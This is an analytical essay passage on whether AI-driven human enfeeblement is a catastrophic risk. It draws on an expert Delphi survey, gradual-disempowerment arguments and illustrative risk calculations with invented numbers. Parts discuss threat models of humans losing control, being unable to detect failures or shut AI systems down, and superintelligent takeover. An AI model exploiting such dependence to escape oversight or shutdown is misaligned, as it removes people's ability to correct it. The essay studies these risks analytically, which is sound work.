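Money can reduce a less likely risk by more than a likelier one if fewer people are working on it. Suppose two risks would be equally bad, one with a 10 percent chance of happening and the other with a 1 percent chance. Hundreds of teams already work on the likelier one, so another million dollars would cut its probability by only a thousandth, or 0.01 percentage points. Nobody works on the other, so the same money would cut its probability by a fiftieth, or 0.02 points. These figures are invented, but they show that a skeptic could prove that enfeeblement is a smaller risk than a pandemic without proving that it deserves less of the next million dollars.

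### How experts rate the nearest equivalents

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's ratings and reasons after each round and can then change their own.

Enfeeblement was not one of the 24 risks. The closest was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people who hand key decisions to AI and may end up "cognitively enfeebled". A neighbouring category, overreliance and unsafe use, combines dependence on AI with different problems, such as becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot or trusting one in a medical emergency.

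Overreliance came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth when experts rated the severity of the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked prominent risks outside their own field, or had worries the severity scale didn't capture.

The second explanation is quite plausible for enfeeblement. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms, but not loss of skill. An expert who feared that people in a country would forget how to run its power grid had to express that as harms such as blackouts or financial losses, and could count only those expected by September 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that security threats may be easier to picture on such a scale than gradual social change.

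Proponents could also cite the finding that experts, on average, gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. But a catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths, which Grey and Segerie also use, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

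The experts' written comments are more informative about a slow risk than their scores. One chose loss of agency as a top concern because they expected people to neglect it for the next five years, when those years might be the only time people can do much to avoid the worst outcomes. The same expert imagined people relying so heavily on millions of AI agents that they couldn't turn the system off to find out what was wrong with it. Another gave loss of agency a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, or 5 percent with precautions, and said that cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. These are individual opinions, and people who chose to answer a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

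### Diminished but alive

In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* (2023), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits accepts that AI will weaken human abilities but denies that this is a catastrophe. He was responding to a statement, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He points out that COVID-19 killed almost 7 million people and that AI was nowhere near able to do that kind of damage.

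Eisikovits thinks the real danger is existential in the philosophical sense, because AI can degrade abilities that people consider essential to being human. If software decides whom to hire and who gets a loan, people will make fewer of these judgements and get worse at them. If students stop writing essays, teachers lose a way of teaching them to think. He expects humanity to survive these losses but to live a poorer life.

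Eisikovits therefore agrees with the proponents about premise 1 but disagrees about premise 4. He offers no measurements to support premise 1, and instead infers it from the lack of practice. He also calls the resulting life impoverished, so he can be accused of moralising as much as Russell can.

His confidence that AI can't cause a sudden disaster is also out of date. He wrote that existing AI performed specific tasks and had too little access to critical infrastructure to do much harm. Two years later, the experts in the Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. They may be too pessimistic, and their threshold for a catastrophe was low. But the possibility of dangerous AI matters for his argument, because he treats the decline of judgement and the danger from AI systems as separate questions.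 If AI does become dangerous, poor judgement does more than diminish people, because they are the ones who have to notice the danger.

### Whether the worry displaces more urgent ones

Eisikovits also complains that talk of an AI cataclysm draws attention away from these subtler harms, including enfeeblement. Other skeptics would count enfeeblement among the speculative dangers that distract people from the harm AI does today.

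They can draw on what Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument, which is about existential risk from AI in general. According to its first premise, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, where they argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards the future.
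- Politicians write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from real harms such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

Swoboda and colleagues find both premises largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Executives in industries such as tobacco have long dominated policy debates while usually playing down the risks. Politicians also continued to address current harms. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while concern about extinction was rising.

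They do allow for some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may help people whom AI treats unfairly now but do nothing to prevent a takeover by a superintelligence.

The argument is even weaker when skeptics apply it to enfeeblement, which gets too little attention to crowd out much else. Precautions against enfeeblement also overlap with things people want anyway. For example, a school that stops its pupils from pasting their homework into a chatbot helps those pupils now, whether or not it also helps civilisation.

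The objection is harder to answer when it is about budgets. A hospital that pays trainees to read scans without AI has less money for nurses. If the software reads scans better than the trainees, today's patients may also get worse care so that patients in thirty years are safer. Some hospitals might accept that, but nobody can tell them how much safer those future patients would be.

### Whether it counts one danger twice

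Another skeptic agrees that people could lose control of their society and that this would be a catastrophe, but she says loss of control is already on the list. Without loss of control, she argues, enfeeblement is only the diminished life that Eisikovits describes, so listing enfeeblement as well counts the same danger twice.

The objection has some merit, because people can lose control without losing any skill. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. Most consumers have money to spend because employers need their labour, and a government funded by taxes on that labour has a reason to listen to them. If AI does the work, the government can tax AI profits instead and has much less reason to care what its citizens want.

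Every citizen of such a country might still know how to run a power station, but the knowledge would give them no leverage because nobody would need them to use it. They might not even be poor, since Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder case in which people live well on benefits or investments while their share of economic influence shrinks. Skills might well decline in the same period, because people have less reason to learn work they expect AI to take over, but that decline wouldn't be why they lost their influence.

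People can also lose their skills while keeping control, at least for a while. In the city whose water-supply AI broke down, for example, people died although nobody had seized power. A list that includes only loss of control would leave out such cases.

The overlap is a problem only when someone adds the risks together. If $A$ is a catastrophe that involves loss of control and $B$ is one that involves enfeeblement, then

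$$P(A \text{ or } B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A \text{ and } B).$$

Suppose the chance of $A$ is 10 percent, the chance of $B$ is 4 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe that involves both is 3 percent. The chance of at least one is then 11 percent, whereas adding the first two figures would give 14. Enfeeblement on its own, including cases like the waterworks, accounts for one percentage point of the 11.

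If enfeeblement should be left off the usual lists because it does most of its damage through other dangers, much else should be left off too. The Delphi study included "competitive dynamics", meaning races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe AI. Such races harm people mainly through the AI that is released, but the experts nevertheless gave them an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. A skeptic who wants lists to contain only final outcomes would have to remove competitive dynamics as well.

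### People who cannot check or switch off the machines

Proponents can therefore concede most of the double-counting objection and argue that enfeeblement is a risk factor for other catastrophes. On this view, people who can't do the work themselves are also unable to check the systems that do it, and they depend on those systems too much to switch them off.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses how enfeeblement could make other risks worse by making AI systems harder to switch off. A hospital may own its diagnostic software, have the legal right to stop using it and know which button to press, but if it has no other way to read scans, it would have to turn patients away. The longer it has gone without radiologists, the more harm a shutdown would do, so the hospital may keep running a system it doubts.

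Skill matters before that point too. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one sequence for stopping a dangerous process, in which people detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene. In the earlier example, the vendor changed the threshold at which the software flags a shadow. To detect the mistake, somebody has to notice that the flags no longer match the scans. To understand it, she has to rule out a faulty scanner or an unusual run of patients. If nobody at the hospital can do either, nobody will press the button, even if pressing it would have no downside. Requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis provides little protection if she can't evaluate what she approves.

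A skeptic can reply that machines can do some of this checking. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that automatic limits can stop a system before anyone understands what has gone wrong, much as a fuse protects people who know nothing about electricity. They also think fallback systems, retained experts and rehearsed procedures can make a shutdown much less disruptive. But someone has to decide where to set the limits. Safeguards that look separate can also fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or information, and an AI that supervises another AI may miss the same errors.

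The risk-factor claim is more modest than what Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about dependence and effective control. Sienicki and Sienicki count dependence as permanent disempowerment only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's course and every realistic way of getting it back.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Sienicki and Sienicki also show how to keep the accounts separate. In simpler notation, the chance of a permanent catastrophe is

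$$pr+g,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a serious AI failure, $r$ is the chance that people never recover from it, and $g$ is the chance of reaching a permanent catastrophe without such a failure, for example through gradual disempowerment. They don't estimate any of these, and all the numbers below are made up.

This example leaves out $g$. Suppose the chance of a serious AI failure is 20 percent, and a society with its skills intact has a 10 percent chance of never recovering from one. The chance of a failure without recovery is then 2 percent. If enfeeblement raises the chance of never recovering to 15 percent, the total becomes 3 percent, an increase of one percentage point.

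If failing to recover meant that everyone died, one percentage point of risk would amount to about 80 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people, more than ten times the COVID-19 toll that Eisikovits gives in Scientific American. But the result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Chance of serious failure | Chance of not recovering, skills intact | Chance of not recovering, enfeebled | Points added |
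|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 15 percent | 1 |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent | 6 |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 10.5 percent | 0.1 |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 15 percent | 0.05 |
| 20 percent | 98 percent | 99 percent | 0.2 |

Enfeeblement matters most if serious failures are fairly likely and skilled people could recover from them when unskilled people couldn't. It hardly matters if the typical failure is a rogue superintelligence that kills everyone, because knowing how to run a waterworks by hand wouldn't prevent that. It also hardly matters if technicians can nearly always fix failures by restoring the previous day's software. Someone who expects either of these should rank enfeeblement low among catastrophic risks, even if she is certain that people will lose their skills.

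In the first row, enfeeblement changes only the chance of recovery. If people also notice fewer errors, serious failures may become more likely. With a 25 percent chance of serious failure and a 15 percent chance of not recovering from it, the chance of a serious failure without recovery is 3.75 percent, which is 1.75 percentage points higher than it would be without enfeeblement.

A society could also become both more enfeebled and safer, because the automation that weakens people's skills may prevent failures, as it has in aviation. If automation reduced the chance of a serious failure from 20 percent to less than about 13 percent, the total would fall below the original 2 percent, even though people would be worse at recovering from the failures that remained.

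Multiplying averages can also understate the risk when heavy reliance on AI makes failure more likely and recovery less likely. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, people rely heavily on AI, and there is a 30 percent chance of serious failure and a 25 percent chance of not recovering from it. In the other, they rely on it lightly, and the chances are 10 and 5 percent. The averages are 20 and 15 percent, as in the first row, but the chance of failure without recovery is 4 percent rather than 3, because failures are more common in the future where people are less able to recover. This is a reason to treat enfeeblement differently from a large national debt, which may also weaken recovery but doesn't grow with reliance on the systems that might fail.

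Even this calculation can count the same risk more than once. Suppose the extra percentage point appears only when people have lost their skills, companies are racing and regulators are weak. Correcting any one of the three would remove the point, so adding up their separate effects would give three points instead of one. The calculation is safer for comparing policies, since a government can use it to ask how much risk it would remove by preserving people's skills and changing nothing else.

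The claim that enfeeblement is a catastrophe of its own is a claim about $g$. If the loss of skill raised $g$ from 1 to 3 percent, it would add two percentage points without any AI failure, which is more than it adds in the first row of the table. But proponents can't attribute all 3 percent to enfeeblement, because people might lose their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe even if they kept all their skills. For example, if a government no longer needed people's taxes, training more engineers would do little to restore the public's influence.
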